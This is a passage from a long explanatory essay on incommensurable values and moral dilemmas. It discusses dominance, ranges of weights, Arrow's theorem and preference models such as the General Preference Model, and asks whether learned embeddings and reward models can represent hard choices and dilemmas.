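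Their method can also estimate how many scores there are. It starts with one and adds more until predictions of held-out choices stop improving. In one test where the true number was two, the measure of fit (closer to zero is better) was −882 with one score, −34 with two and −42 with three. On five engineering datasets with three measured outcomes each, such as the roughness, strength and stretch of a printed part, the method picked three scores every time.

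The engineering data also show that forced choices can reduce accuracy. The rival models could not accept "both" answers, so the researchers turned each one into a preference, either by tossing a coin or by following the majority of the three outcomes. On the printed parts, the model that accepted "both" was 90% accurate. The rivals reached 84% to 87% with the majority rule and about 74% with coin tosses. One rival did slightly better on another dataset, with 93% against 91%.

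A computer generated all the choices in these tests by applying the dominance rule to separate scores. The results therefore show that a computer can recover such scores from the choices they produce, but not that people choose this way. The model also assumes that no two different options are equally good, so every "both" counts as incommensurability. A person might instead keep two options because they are equally good, or because she doesn't yet know what she needs. Benavoli and colleagues mention lack of knowledge as one source of such answers, but their model doesn't distinguish it from a conflict between values.

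More recent work has mainly extended these models and made them easier to use. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) combines nine models in one software library, including some for choices based on several conflicting utilities. Drago and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, with a model that lets people answer "incomparable".

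### The atrocity and the slice of cake

Wang objects that dominance leaves far too many options unranked. For example, nobody finds it hard to choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. But if one coordinate measures lives saved and another measures enjoyment of dessert, neither option dominates the other.

The student's options have the same problem. A much better version of joining might be at (10, 0.9), which does far more for France than A and slightly less for his mother. It doesn't dominate staying, or even A. Joining can't dominate staying while it does less for his mother, however much it helps France. So dominance on these coordinates doesn't meet the requirement that a large enough improvement should settle the choice.

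Adding coordinates makes it harder to rank options. If two options have independent random scores, the chance that one scores higher than the other on every coordinate is 50% with two coordinates but only about 0.2% with ten. A detailed embedding of moral considerations would therefore leave almost every pair unranked.

Wang adds that dominance cannot distinguish incommensurability from equality. A shopper might value three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges, or might find the two bundles incommensurable. Neither bundle dominates the other in either case.

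Both criticisms concern using a separate score for each value. A multi-utility representation allows any scores, including ones that combine values.

### A range of weights

One way to combine the values is to give what an option does for France a weight w and what it does for his mother a weight 1 − w, where w can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. One option counts as better than another only if its weighted total is higher at every weight in that range. The gap between the two totals changes in a straight line as w changes, so an option with the higher total at both 0.4 and 0.6 also has the higher total at every weight between them. We therefore need to compare the totals only at those two weights.

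| Option | For France | For his mother | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining (A) | 3 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Joining, shorter wait (A+) | 3.1 | 1 | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| Staying (B) | 1 | 3 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Staying, more money (B+) | 1 | 3.1 | 2.26 | 1.84 |
| Joining, far more useful | 10 | 0.9 | 4.54 | 6.36 |

A and B remain unranked because staying has the higher total at 0.4 and joining has the higher total at 0.6. The small improvements change neither result. The far more useful version of joining has a higher total than staying at both 0.4 and 0.6, so it is better. The rule is still dominance, but it now applies to the last two columns of the table instead of the first two.

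The size of improvement needed to settle a choice now depends on how different the options are. If one option does d units more for France and the other does d units more for his mother, the first must do a further d/2 units for France in order to win. For joining and staying, d is 2, so joining must gain one unit. If two options differ by a tenth as much, a tenth of that gain is enough. This dependence, which a fixed margin cannot reproduce, fits Chang's remark that the small improvement argument works best for very different items.

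The repair requires more information than dominance does, because it uses weighted totals. Dominance depends only on the order of options on each coordinate, so stretching part of a scale doesn't affect it. A weighted total also depends on the size of the gaps, so someone must be able to say that the step from 1 to 3 for France is twice the step from 1 to 2. Many people who doubt that values have a common unit will doubt this too.

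More considerations can also require more totals. With three considerations, the permitted weights might fill a triangle, and computing a total at each of its three corners would be enough. If the region has a curved edge, a few corners are not enough, so a fixed set of totals could only approximate it.

Exact equality is rare with a range of weights, because two options tie at every weight only if they do equally well for France and equally well for his mother. Wang's indifferent shopper trades apples for oranges at an exact rate, which only a single weight can represent. Some comparisons therefore need a range of weights, while others need a single weight.

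### What makes a weight permissible?

Hájek and Rabinowicz give this model a philosophical basis. They think typical cases of incommensurability arise because options do better on different criteria and there are no fixed "exchange rates" between them. Several ways of weighting the criteria are admissible, and each produces a permissible ranking. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking. Two options are incommensurable if their order differs between permissible rankings.

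In the theory of value that Hájek and Rabinowicz use, A is better than B if a person ought to prefer A, and a preference is permissible unless a person ought not to have it. A weight of 0.6 for France is therefore one of the weights that a reasonable person could adopt, not a guess at some true weight.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also argue that incommensurability comes in degrees. In their example, it is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Replacing Bach with Chopin makes the comparison a little easier, Schumann makes it easier still, and Salieri, the mediocre composer in the film *Amadeus*, makes it easy. They suggest measuring the degree by the proportion of permissible rankings that put one option first. For the student, one could use the share of the weight range on which joining beats staying. That share is half when joining scores 3 for France, 56% at 3.1, 78% at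 3.5 and 100% above 4.

Even if one option ranks above another in a high share of the permissible rankings, a system should not treat it as "better". Suppose three rankings are permissible: X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in two rankings out of three, so a system that followed the majority would rank the options in a circle. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature to answer an argument of Parfit's about populations, in which a series of steps that each look like an improvement leads from a population of excellent lives to a huge one whose lives are barely worth living. They reply that some steps are only "almost better", so the last population need not be better than the first. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, accept that degrees are an advance but argue that this solution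 comes "at great cost".

Wang bases a proposal for AI systems on permissible rankings. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, instead of just one. If all the models score the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings conflict, the agent treats the choice as hard. Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

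Wang contrasts this group of models with robust optimisation, an engineering method that uses a continuous range of weights. For weighted totals, the two end weights leave the same pairs unranked as the full range does. However, robust optimisation assumes that one weight is correct but unknown, while Wang's proposal assumes that no single weight is correct. The proposal therefore depends on why the models differ. If engineers trained several copies on the same data, the copies would disagree partly through random error, and such disagreement would not show that a choice was hard.

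### Exact ends and vague values

A range of weights accounts for non-equality, small improvements and large improvements on the earlier checklist, but it does not by itself produce fuzzy boundaries. If joining scores 3.99 for France and 1 for his mother, it is incommensurable with staying, but if the score for France rises to 4.01, joining is better. It is hard to believe that two hundredths of a unit make that difference, or that a weight of 0.6 is reasonable and a weight of 0.601 is not.

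Rabinowicz solves this by making it vague which rankings are permissible. Suppose the range of permissible weights can acceptably be set anywhere from 0.45–0.55, the narrowest, to 0.35–0.65, the widest. Joining is then definitely better than staying if it scores above 4.71 for France, and definitely not better if it scores below 3.44. Between those scores, it is indeterminate whether joining is better than staying or incommensurable with it. At a score of 3, the two options are definitely incommensurable, because even within the narrowest range some weights put joining ahead and others put staying ahead. The model therefore allows both vagueness and incommensurability, which Broome thought could not coexist.

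This blurs the boundary, but the vagueness still begins and ends at exact points, 3.44 and 4.71. Making those points vague would only produce more exact points. A computer using fixed numbers must stop somewhere, so it can only approximate a blurred boundary. A digital map of a mountain has the same limitation, and for most purposes the approximation would probably do no harm.

The same weights also fit the vagueness view, on which each weight is one way to make the word "better" exact. On that view, one of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) definitely holds between two options, whereas on the permissibility reading none of them does. The vectors and the range of weights are identical in both cases, so a faithful representation must include a statement of what the weights stand for.

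### Fifteen relations

Order alone cannot distinguish parity from incomparability either, because in both cases neither option is better and they are not equal. Rabinowicz separates them by which attitudes are permissible. A person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no preference. An indifferent person is equally ready to choose either option, while a person with no preference sees reasons on both sides and has not balanced them.

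For any pair of options, at least one of the four attitudes must be permissible. That leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, each a distinct relation between the two options. The main ones are as follows.

| Relation | Prefer A | Indifferent | Prefer B | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equally good | No | Yes | No | No |
| B is better | No | No | Yes | No |
| On a par (four combinations) | Yes | Either | Yes | Either |
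| Incomparable | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of the other combinations have no ordinary name. If joining scores exactly 4 for France, it ties with staying at w = 0.4 and wins at every higher weight. It is then permissible to prefer joining or to be indifferent, but not to prefer staying. On Rabinowicz's definitions, joining is at least as good as staying but neither better nor equally good, whereas under the dominance rule it is better.

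Rabinowicz presents the fifteen relations as logical possibilities and thinks some may have no real examples. True incomparability might occur in tragic cases, such as a mother who must choose which of her children will live, where it may be as wrong to prefer one child as to be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Johan Gustafsson's argument that if Chang's case for a fourth value relation succeeds, a similar argument yields a fourth kind of preference. The table would then need another column.

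A range of weights cannot represent incomparability in this sense, because each weight either ranks one option above the other or makes them equal, so no permissible ranking leaves a pair unranked. Any disagreement between weights about a pair therefore counts as parity.

An embedding could allow gaps by sorting its scores into groups. The student has two totals, one at 0.4 and one at 0.6. If each total is a permissible ranking on its own, it is permissible to prefer either joining or staying, and the options are on a par. If the two totals instead form a single permissible ranking, which places one option above the other only when both totals do, the only permissible attitude is to have no preference, and the options are incomparable. The two cases have the same vectors and the same verdicts about which of the student's options is better, and differ only in how the totals are grouped.

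For other reasons, Bosi and colleagues allow a score to be undefined for some options. Two options can then be unranked either because their scores conflict or because no score covers both. An embedding could represent parity with conflicting scores and incomparability with the lack of a shared score. It would have to mark missing coordinates explicitly, since an ordinary vector has a number in every position.

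### Does a range of exchange rates still set a price?

Someone who believes in incommensurable values may find all this beside the point, because a range of exchange rates is still a set of exchange rates, and some people deny that certain goods have any. Joseph Raz imagined someone offering a person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks their refusal expresses the judgment that companionship and money are incommensurable. He thinks this judgment is part of what makes such a relationship possible, writing that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations".

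Raz did not mean that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, and he denied that. He thought such a person is incapable of companionship, though the life they have chosen may be good in many ways.

A range of weights misrepresents this case. Suppose a month apart reduces companionship by ten units, and the weight on companionship is between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on money. Any payment above 15 units then makes leaving better at every weight in the range. A wider range raises this threshold, but a large enough payment still makes leaving better as long as the weight on money has a minimum above zero.

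A multi-utility representation need not contain any exchange rates, which answers part of the objection. The scores in Hack and colleagues' construction only record whether one option is at least as good as another. Such scores exist for every transitive relation, including one on which no sum of money makes leaving better, so a set of scores doesn't imply that the person has a price. Separate coordinates for companionship and money also represent the case well, because neither leaving for money nor staying dominates the other, whatever the sum. Raz's example requires this result, although the same result was absurd for the atrocity and the cake.

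Letting the weights range widely for some pairs of values and narrowly for others does not by itself keep companionship from having a price, because minimum exchange rates multiply along a chain of values. Suppose a unit of money is always worth at least half a unit of a sister's education, and a unit of her education is always worth at least half a unit of companionship. A unit of money is then worth at least a quarter of a unit of companionship, and any sum above 40 units outweighs the month apart. The only way to avoid this is to have no minimum rate for at least one link in every such chain. That would leave many more choices unranked, including some that people find easy, such as whether to miss an evening at home to earn the money for a sister's school fees.

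A more promising answer is to describe the options in more detail. Many people spend a month away from a spouse for a well-paid job without treating their marriage as for sale. In Raz's example, the offer to buy the absence provokes the indignation. An embedding could have a coordinate for what an act expresses, separate from the companionship and money it brings, with no exchange rate between that coordinate and the others. It would then rank ordinary absences for work but leave the purchased absence unranked.

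Chang objects that on Raz's account incommensurability depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. If Raz is right despite this, two people could face the same offer and the options could be incommensurable for only one of them, because only that person has a marriage of the kind Raz describes. The permitted weights would then have to depend on the person as well as on the options.

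## Can the separate scores be combined without a fixed exchange rate?

A range of weights replaces one exchange rate between France and the student's mother with many. Dominance uses no exchange rate, but it leaves almost every pair unranked. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking for the group, shows what is possible between these two approaches. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) applies it to words like "healthy" and "good", whose use depends on several dimensions. Each dimension takes the place of a voter, and the problem is to combine the rankings on each dimension into an overall ranking.

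### Arrow's theorem for dimensions

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining preferences can meet a short list of plausible conditions. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's version for dimensions, the conditions are:

1. The rule uses only the order of the options on each dimension. It ignores the size of the gaps and never compares an amount on one dimension with an amount on another.
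2. The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
3. The rule produces a ranking whatever scores the options have.
4. If one option scores higher than another on every dimension, it is better overall.
5. How two options compare overall depends only on the scores of those two.
6. No dimension is a dictator, meaning that a higher score on it always makes an option better overall.

With at least three options and a finite number of dimensions, no rule satisfies all six.

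Two dimensions are enough to show why. Joining does more for France, and staying does more for his mother. The rule can't consider how much more, and the other conditions force it to treat every pair that splits this way alike. If the option that does more for France always wins, France is a dictator, and if the other option always wins, his mother is. The only alternative is that all such pairs tie. But an improved version of joining might do slightly more for both France and his mother, while still doing less for her than staying does. Both versions of joining would then tie with staying, so they would have to tie with each other. Yet the improved version must be better, because it scores higher on both dimensions. This is the small improvement argument again, except that it now relies on the conditions on the rule instead of anyone's intuition about hard choices.

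If all six conditions applied to "healthy", one person could be healthier than another only in some respect, never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that implausible, because people use such words without trouble. They think the first two conditions are the best candidates for rejection.

### What each way out gives up

If we give up completeness, we can rank options by dominance. The economist John Weymark proved in 1984 that dominance is then the only transitive rule that relies just on the order of options on each dimension, treats all dimensions alike, and ranks an option higher if it does better on one dimension and no worse on the others. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that dimensions deserve equal treatment. Fairness requires treating voters equally, but one dimension of health may matter more than another.

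If we give up transitivity, we can combine the scores by majority rule, under which the option that scores higher on more dimensions is better. Majority rule can rank options in a circle, as it did with the three permissible rankings in the last section. Stuart Rachels, like Temkin, accepts that "better" can be circular in this way.

The remaining option is to allow gaps on one dimension to be compared with gaps on another. A weighted sum then satisfies all the other conditions, but its weights are exchange rates.

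Multiplying the scores removes the need for a common unit if each dimension has a true zero, as length does. Joining at (3, 1) and staying at (1, 3) both come to 3. If we halve the unit for France, the scores become (6, 1) and (2, 3), and both products are 6, so the options still tie. Adding the scores would have turned the tie into 7 against 5. But multiplication still sets an exchange rate in percentage terms, because doubling an option's score for France makes up for halving its score for his mother. Raising the scores to different powers before multiplying changes that rate but does not remove it. The rule also ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equal, so a shorter wait, at (3.1, 1), beats staying. Finally, it needs scores that are never negative, while the coordinates of a learned vector usually can be.

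Neither adding nor multiplying the scores determines how much weight each one should get. D'Ambrosio and Hedden take this as a reason to think comparisons such as "healthier" are vague. They imagine Bill, who has strong muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and a series of versions of Suzy. Her muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his, and her heart is slightly better in each version than in the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but no single step seems to be the one where she stops being less healthy than him. Their framework would allow incomplete rankings, but they lean towards explaining such cases by vagueness.

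### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

Arrow's conditions treat every dimension as a bare ordering. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, consider a harder case, in which some dimensions carry more information than others. They distinguish three main types of scale:

- On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, it also makes sense to say that one gap is twice another, but the zero is arbitrary.
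- On a ratio scale, such as mass, the zero is real, so one thing can have twice as much as another.

A person's welfare might depend on her pleasure, how far her desires are satisfied, and her contemplation of beauty. Pleasure perhaps has a ratio scale, desire satisfaction may have only an interval scale, and contemplation of beauty may have only an order. We could treat all three as orders, but we would lose information about pleasure that seems to matter. Or we could turn the order for beauty into numbers, for example by counting how many alternatives rank below each one, but then the numbers would depend on which alternatives happen to be on the list.

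Suppose the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with its own type of scale, and amounts in different groups are not comparable. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that, under the following conditions, one group determines the whole ranking and the others cannot even break ties. The ranking must still be complete and transitive and meet Arrow's third, fourth and fifth conditions. Options with the same score on every dimension must be equally good, very small changes in scores must not overturn a strict verdict, and rescaling any group in a way its scale type permits must leave the ranking unchanged.

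The student's case shows how this happens. Joining is at (3, 1) and staying is at (1, 3), with the score for France first. Dividing the scores for France by a large enough number almost eliminates the gap between the two options on that dimension. If his mother's interests can break a tie, and small changes don't overturn verdicts, staying must be better. By the same reasoning, dividing the scores for his mother instead makes joining better. But rescaling isn't supposed to change the verdict. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for one of the two dimensions never to count, even in a tie.

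Someone who believes in incommensurable options has an easy reply, which is to drop completeness. Hedden and Nebel acknowledge that dominance would then satisfy the rest, but they favour completeness, which Nebel also defends with Dorr. They consider several other replies:

- **Strict priority.** A rule that lets small changes overturn verdicts can give one dimension absolute priority. That is implausible for many concepts. On David Lewis's account, for example, the laws of nature strike the best balance between simplicity and information. If simplicity always came first, the laws would be mere logic, and if information always came first, they would include every fact there is.
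- **Facts outside the dimensions.** Susan Hurley described a theory in which equality matters more when someone falls below a minimum standard of living. Hedden and Nebel answer that falling below the minimum may itself be a further dimension.
- **Comparing across groups.** They find it nonsensical to ask whether someone knows more than she enjoys.

### Changing the units and changing the facts

Their own answer is that the condition about rescaling confuses a change of unit with a change in the quantities being measured. Suppose two people measure some boxes, and every number in one list is double the corresponding number in the other. One person may have used half-inches and the other inches, or they may disagree about how big the boxes are. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. An overall ranking should not depend on the choice of unit, but it may well depend on the actual sizes.

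Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the degrees they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. Dividing the scores for France by a thousand now means that both options really do a thousandth as much for France. There is no reason the verdict should stay the same after that change, so the argument for a dictatorial group loses a premise.

This answer blocks a proof that an overall ranking is impossible, without providing such a ranking. Hedden and Nebel acknowledge this and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

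A learned coordinate has no fixed unit, because a network can multiply it by ten, divide its weight by ten, and produce the same outputs. Adding two such coordinates gives a meaningful total only if we know what quality each one measures, what degree of it each number stands for, and how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other. Even hand-made scores have this problem. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, has separate ratings for following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Adding them assumes that a step from 3 to 4 in honesty is worth the same as a step from 3 to 4 in helpfulness, though the raters may have meant only that one response was more honest than another. Distance and cosine also add up contributions from every coordinate, so using them requires the same kind of assumption.

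### Preferences that run in a circle

Some machine-learning researchers have taken the other way out of Arrow's theorem and given up transitivity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector and scores pairs of responses. In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates, and the score of a over b is

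a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping a and b reverses its sign, so every response scores zero against itself. A positive score means that people probably prefer a to b, and the usual logistic formula converts the score into the probability of that preference. For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from a to b, so a response beats any other that lies less than a half-turn anticlockwise from it.

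Put three responses on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

| Response | Vector | Beats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | Y | 0.866 |
| Y | (−0.5, 0.866) | Z | 0.866 |
| Z | (−0.5, −0.866) | X | 0.866 |

Each response beats the next with a probability of about 70%, and a scale factor can raise that as high as needed to fit the data. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, because X's reward would have to be higher than itself. But the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the new model, because if every second coordinate is 1, the score is the difference between the first coordinates.

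Larger versions use several planes, with two coordinates for each, and add the scores from all the planes. With enough planes, the model can reproduce any table of skew-symmetric scores. It still computes only one vector per response, whereas a model that takes responses in pairs as input has to run once for every pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four small datasets of circular preferences, with 216 to 363 examples each. It predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 62.9% correctly. Any single ranking must get at least one comparison in a circle of three wrong, so those models could have reached at most about 67%. The test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, though the pairs were different.

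These datasets can contain circular preferences even if no person had them. Zhang and colleagues built the circles from UltraFeedback's ratings by changing the criterion between pairs. For example, X might beat Y on honesty, Y might beat Z on helpfulness, and Z might beat X on honesty. On honesty alone, the order is Z, X, Y. They also present examples that they think form circles without a change of criterion. But ratings on a single criterion are numbers and can't form a circle, so any circle must come from how the criteria combine. The result shows that the geometry can represent circular preferences, but it is little evidence of how often people's values produce them.

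The new model raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

### Two successors from May 2026

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a circle. A single plane has no position for a fourth response that beats all three in the circle, because a response beats only those within a half-turn ahead of it, and three responses 120 degrees apart never all fit in a half-turn. A second plane solves this case, but they prove that for any fixed number of planes, there is some larger circle for which no position beats every member.

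Their model adds an ordinary reward to the circular score:

score of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + circular part.

With one plane and vectors of length one, the circular part is at most 1 before scaling, so a response whose reward is more than 1 higher is always preferred. In tests with one dominant response and three others that beat each other in a circle, the combined model found the dominant response faster than the General Preference Model and was more accurate in the end. On RewardBench 2, the combined model averaged 57.6% with a small language model and 71.0% with a larger one, while the best rival averaged 56.4% and 70.1%.

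The two parts separate less cleanly in practice than in theory. The circular part contains no hidden ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues also point to a gain of about one percentage point on questions called "Ties", which have several equally valid answers and so test how a model handles equality rather than incommensurability.

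Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, used the General Preference Model to train a chatbot, aiming to stop it from improving on one aspect of quality, such as length, at the expense of the rest. For each prompt, the chatbot writes eight responses. The method scores each response against the others in each of three planes, rescales the scores so that all planes have the same spread, and adds them using weights that depend on the prompt. A monitor adjusts the weights if one plane starts to dominate. An automated judge compared the trained chatbot, and another trained with a single reward, against a fixed reference model. After a correction for length, the first won 56.5% of its comparisons and the second won 41.9%.

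Keeping the planes separate for longer evidently helped, but the last step is still a weighted sum, which ranks all eight responses completely and so brings back an exchange rate, though not a fixed one. Because the rescaling depends on the spread within the group, which of two responses ranks higher can depend on the other six, and this violates Arrow's fifth condition. This dependence may be harmless in training, where the aim is to improve the chatbot on average, but it is hard to defend in an account of which response is really better.

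### Does a zero score mean incommensurable?

The General Preference Model scores pairs, so it escapes the proof that no single score can represent the small improvement pattern. Use two planes, and put both versions of joining in one and both versions of staying in the other:

- joining: (3, 1, 0, 0)
- joining with a shorter wait: (3.1, 1, 0, 0)
- staying: (0, 0, 3, 1)
- staying with more money: (0, 0, 3.1, 1)

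Each improved version beats the original by 0.1. Every score between a version of joining and a version of staying is zero, because wherever one vector has nonzero entries, the other has zeros. Scaling the vectors to length one, as Zhang and colleagues do, would change the sizes of the scores but not their signs.

The fit depends on those exact zeros. Suppose training leaves small numbers in the first two coordinates of staying:

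| First two coordinates of staying | Joining over staying | Shorter wait over staying | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Neither version ranks above or below staying |
| (0.03, 0) | −0.03 | −0.03 | Staying beats both |
| (0.03, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.032 | Both beat staying |
| (0.061, 0.02) | −0.001 | 0.001 | Staying falls between them |

Only (0, 0) makes both scores zero, so almost any error turns the hard choice into a ranking. With the range of weights from the last section, moving each option by a hundredth of a unit would not change any verdict.

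A cut-off makes the fit less sensitive to errors. If only scores above 0.05 count as preferences, the errors in the table do no harm, and each small improvement still counts because it scores 0.1. This works whichever side we improve, which would be impossible with a margin on a single score. But an improvement that scores 0.04 would no longer count as a preference, so the errors must always be smaller than the smallest improvement we care about.

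Separate planes also make large improvements irrelevant. However much joining helps France, it scores zero against staying as long as it remains in its own plane. We could make an outstanding version of joining win by giving it some coordinates in staying's plane, but the geometry doesn't determine when to do this, so we would already have to know which option should win.

A score of zero also doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones, because two options with the same vector score zero against each other. The small improvement test would separate the two cases, but on a trained model its result would depend on the small scores that training leaves uncertain.

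Unlike a single reward, the General Preference Model can accurately predict the student's forced choices in the earlier example. It can do so with scores of 0 for joining over staying, about 4.6 for the shorter wait over the longer one, and 0.12 for the shorter wait over staying. However, it still can't record that he made two of those choices without a preference.

### A circle is not a gap

Circular preferences and incommensurability are easy to confuse because a single reward can represent neither. In a circle, one option in every pair is clearly preferred, but the preferences are not transitive. When two options are incommensurable, neither is at least as good as the other, though the relation "at least as good as" can still be transitive. A model could therefore predict every circular preference correctly without having learned anything about hard choices like the student's.

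Cycles and incommensurability also affect choice differently. In a cycle of three options, each is worse than one of the others, so a person who keeps trading up will return to where she began. When two options are incommensurable, the student makes no mistake by picking either.

Zhang and colleagues handle circles with the von Neumann winner, an idea from game theory. It is a lottery over the options that, on average, does at least as well as any alternative. For the circle of three, it picks each response a third of the time. When the options are joining, joining with a shorter wait, and staying, with the exact zeros above, any lottery between the shorter wait and staying qualifies, and none that includes the longer wait does. Someone who finds the options incommensurable should want this result. But an error of only 0.03 in staying's first coordinate makes staying every time the only winner.

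## Can a space represent a genuine moral dilemma?

A moral dilemma concerns what someone ought to do, whereas scores, rankings and ranges of weights concern how options compare. A person in a dilemma ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a case from Plato that fails the last condition. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. He has a duty to return it and a duty to protect people from harm, but protecting people plainly matters more, so he faces a conflict but not a dilemma.

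### The same value on both sides

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children may live and that she must choose which. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same reason to save her son as to save her daughter, so her dilemma doesn't depend on incommensurable values. Philosophers call dilemmas like this symmetrical. They are especially hard to resolve by ranking moral rules, because the same rule supports both choices.

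Rabinowicz suggested that a mother's choice between her children might be truly incomparable, but she would face a dilemma even if the two outcomes were exactly equally good. In that case, an embedding could get every comparison right by giving both outcomes the same score and giving a lower score to losing both children. A shopper who can have either of two identical tins of soup or go without lunch also has two tied options that are both better than the third, so an embedding that represents only comparisons treats the mother and the shopper alike.

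Incommensurability can also occur without any duty, as in the choice between a legal and a musical career. All four combinations are possible:

| | A duty on each side | No duty on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Sophie's children | Two identical tins of soup |
| Incommensurable | Sartre's student, on one reading | A legal or a musical career |

### Is a dilemma a contradiction?

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow genuine dilemmas. Philosophers have seriously challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

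"He ought to join" and "he ought to stay" can both be true even if he cannot do both, so a dilemma need not be a contradiction. A contradiction would require both "he ought to join" and "it is not the case that he ought to join". Ruth Marcus similarly counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer's duties to keep her client's secrets and to be candid with the court clash when the client commits perjury, but they are consistent in Marcus's sense because she could always meet both in a world without perjury.

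To derive a contradiction, one has to add further principles. The best-known derivation adds two. "Ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Agglomeration means that someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. For the student, the argument runs:

1. He ought to join, and he ought to stay.
2. By agglomeration, he ought to both join and stay.
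3. He cannot both join and stay.
4. Since ought implies can, it is not the case that he ought to both join and stay.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

Another derivation uses neither principle. It assumes that anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves, and that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The student ought to stay, and staying necessarily involves not joining, so he ought not to join. But he also ought to join, which contradicts the second assumption.

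Everyone in the debate has to give something up:

| What to give up | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| Ought implies can | E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg |
| Agglomeration | Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen |
| A duty extends to whatever necessarily comes with it | A common choice among defenders of dilemmas |
| No act is both obligatory and forbidden | Few people; Lemmon thought only truisms and paradoxes would be left |
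| Genuine dilemmas | Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman |

Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, explains Williams's choice with the story of Agamemnon, who ought to lead the Greek expedition to Troy and ought not to kill his daughter Iphigenia. Military commanders with children can ordinarily meet both obligations. Agamemnon cannot, because the goddess Artemis will hold up the expedition until he sacrifices Iphigenia. Williams concluded that such conflicts come from the way the world happens to be, so they can arise even for someone whose beliefs about his duties are true and consistent.

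Dropping agglomeration altogether also blocks harmless reasoning. Someone who has promised to visit one friend in the morning and another in the afternoon surely ought to make both visits. The logician Mathieu Beirlaen therefore proposed allowing the inference only when the person can do both things. Matchett thinks this comes closer to ordinary reasoning, but points out that it does not help Agamemnon decide.

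Most of the debate has been about "ought implies can" and agglomeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles in the other derivation are more plausibly true by virtue of their meaning. A defender of dilemmas who rejects only agglomeration therefore still has to answer the harder argument. Defenders also need a reason to reject a principle other than the dilemmas themselves, or the two sides reach a standoff.

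### Remorse, regret and the either-or duty

Williams and Marcus also argued that moral dilemmas exist by appealing to moral residue, which is what a person still owes or fittingly regrets after choosing. If the student joins the Free French, he will probably feel remorse about leaving his mother, and that remorse will be appropriate. Remorse about not fighting will be just as appropriate if he stays. If remorse is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, he does wrong whatever he chooses.

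Opponents reply that this assumes what it sets out to prove. An army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. The student may feel the same kind of regret, and calling it remorse already assumes that he has failed in a duty. Williams himself distinguished regret at having to do something appalling from regret at doing something one ought not to have done.

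People can also owe something without having done wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down. Someone who is not at fault can also feel something very like guilt. In one example, a careful driver called Bill kills a seven-year-old boy whose sled skids under his car, and most people would understand why Bill feels this way.

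Those who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist can also say that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, since that is the best she can do, and that she meets this duty whichever child she picks. This seems natural when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, since few would say that she must do wrong. Some philosophers find the account less convincing when every available act is forbidden, and the Stanford Encyclopedia puts Sophie's case in that group.

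Neither argument settles whether dilemmas exist, so an embedding should not have an answer built in by accident. It needs to be able to represent Sophie as having two separate duties or as having a single either-or duty, and to distinguish both cases from that of the shopper, who has no duty.

### How opposed reasons cancel

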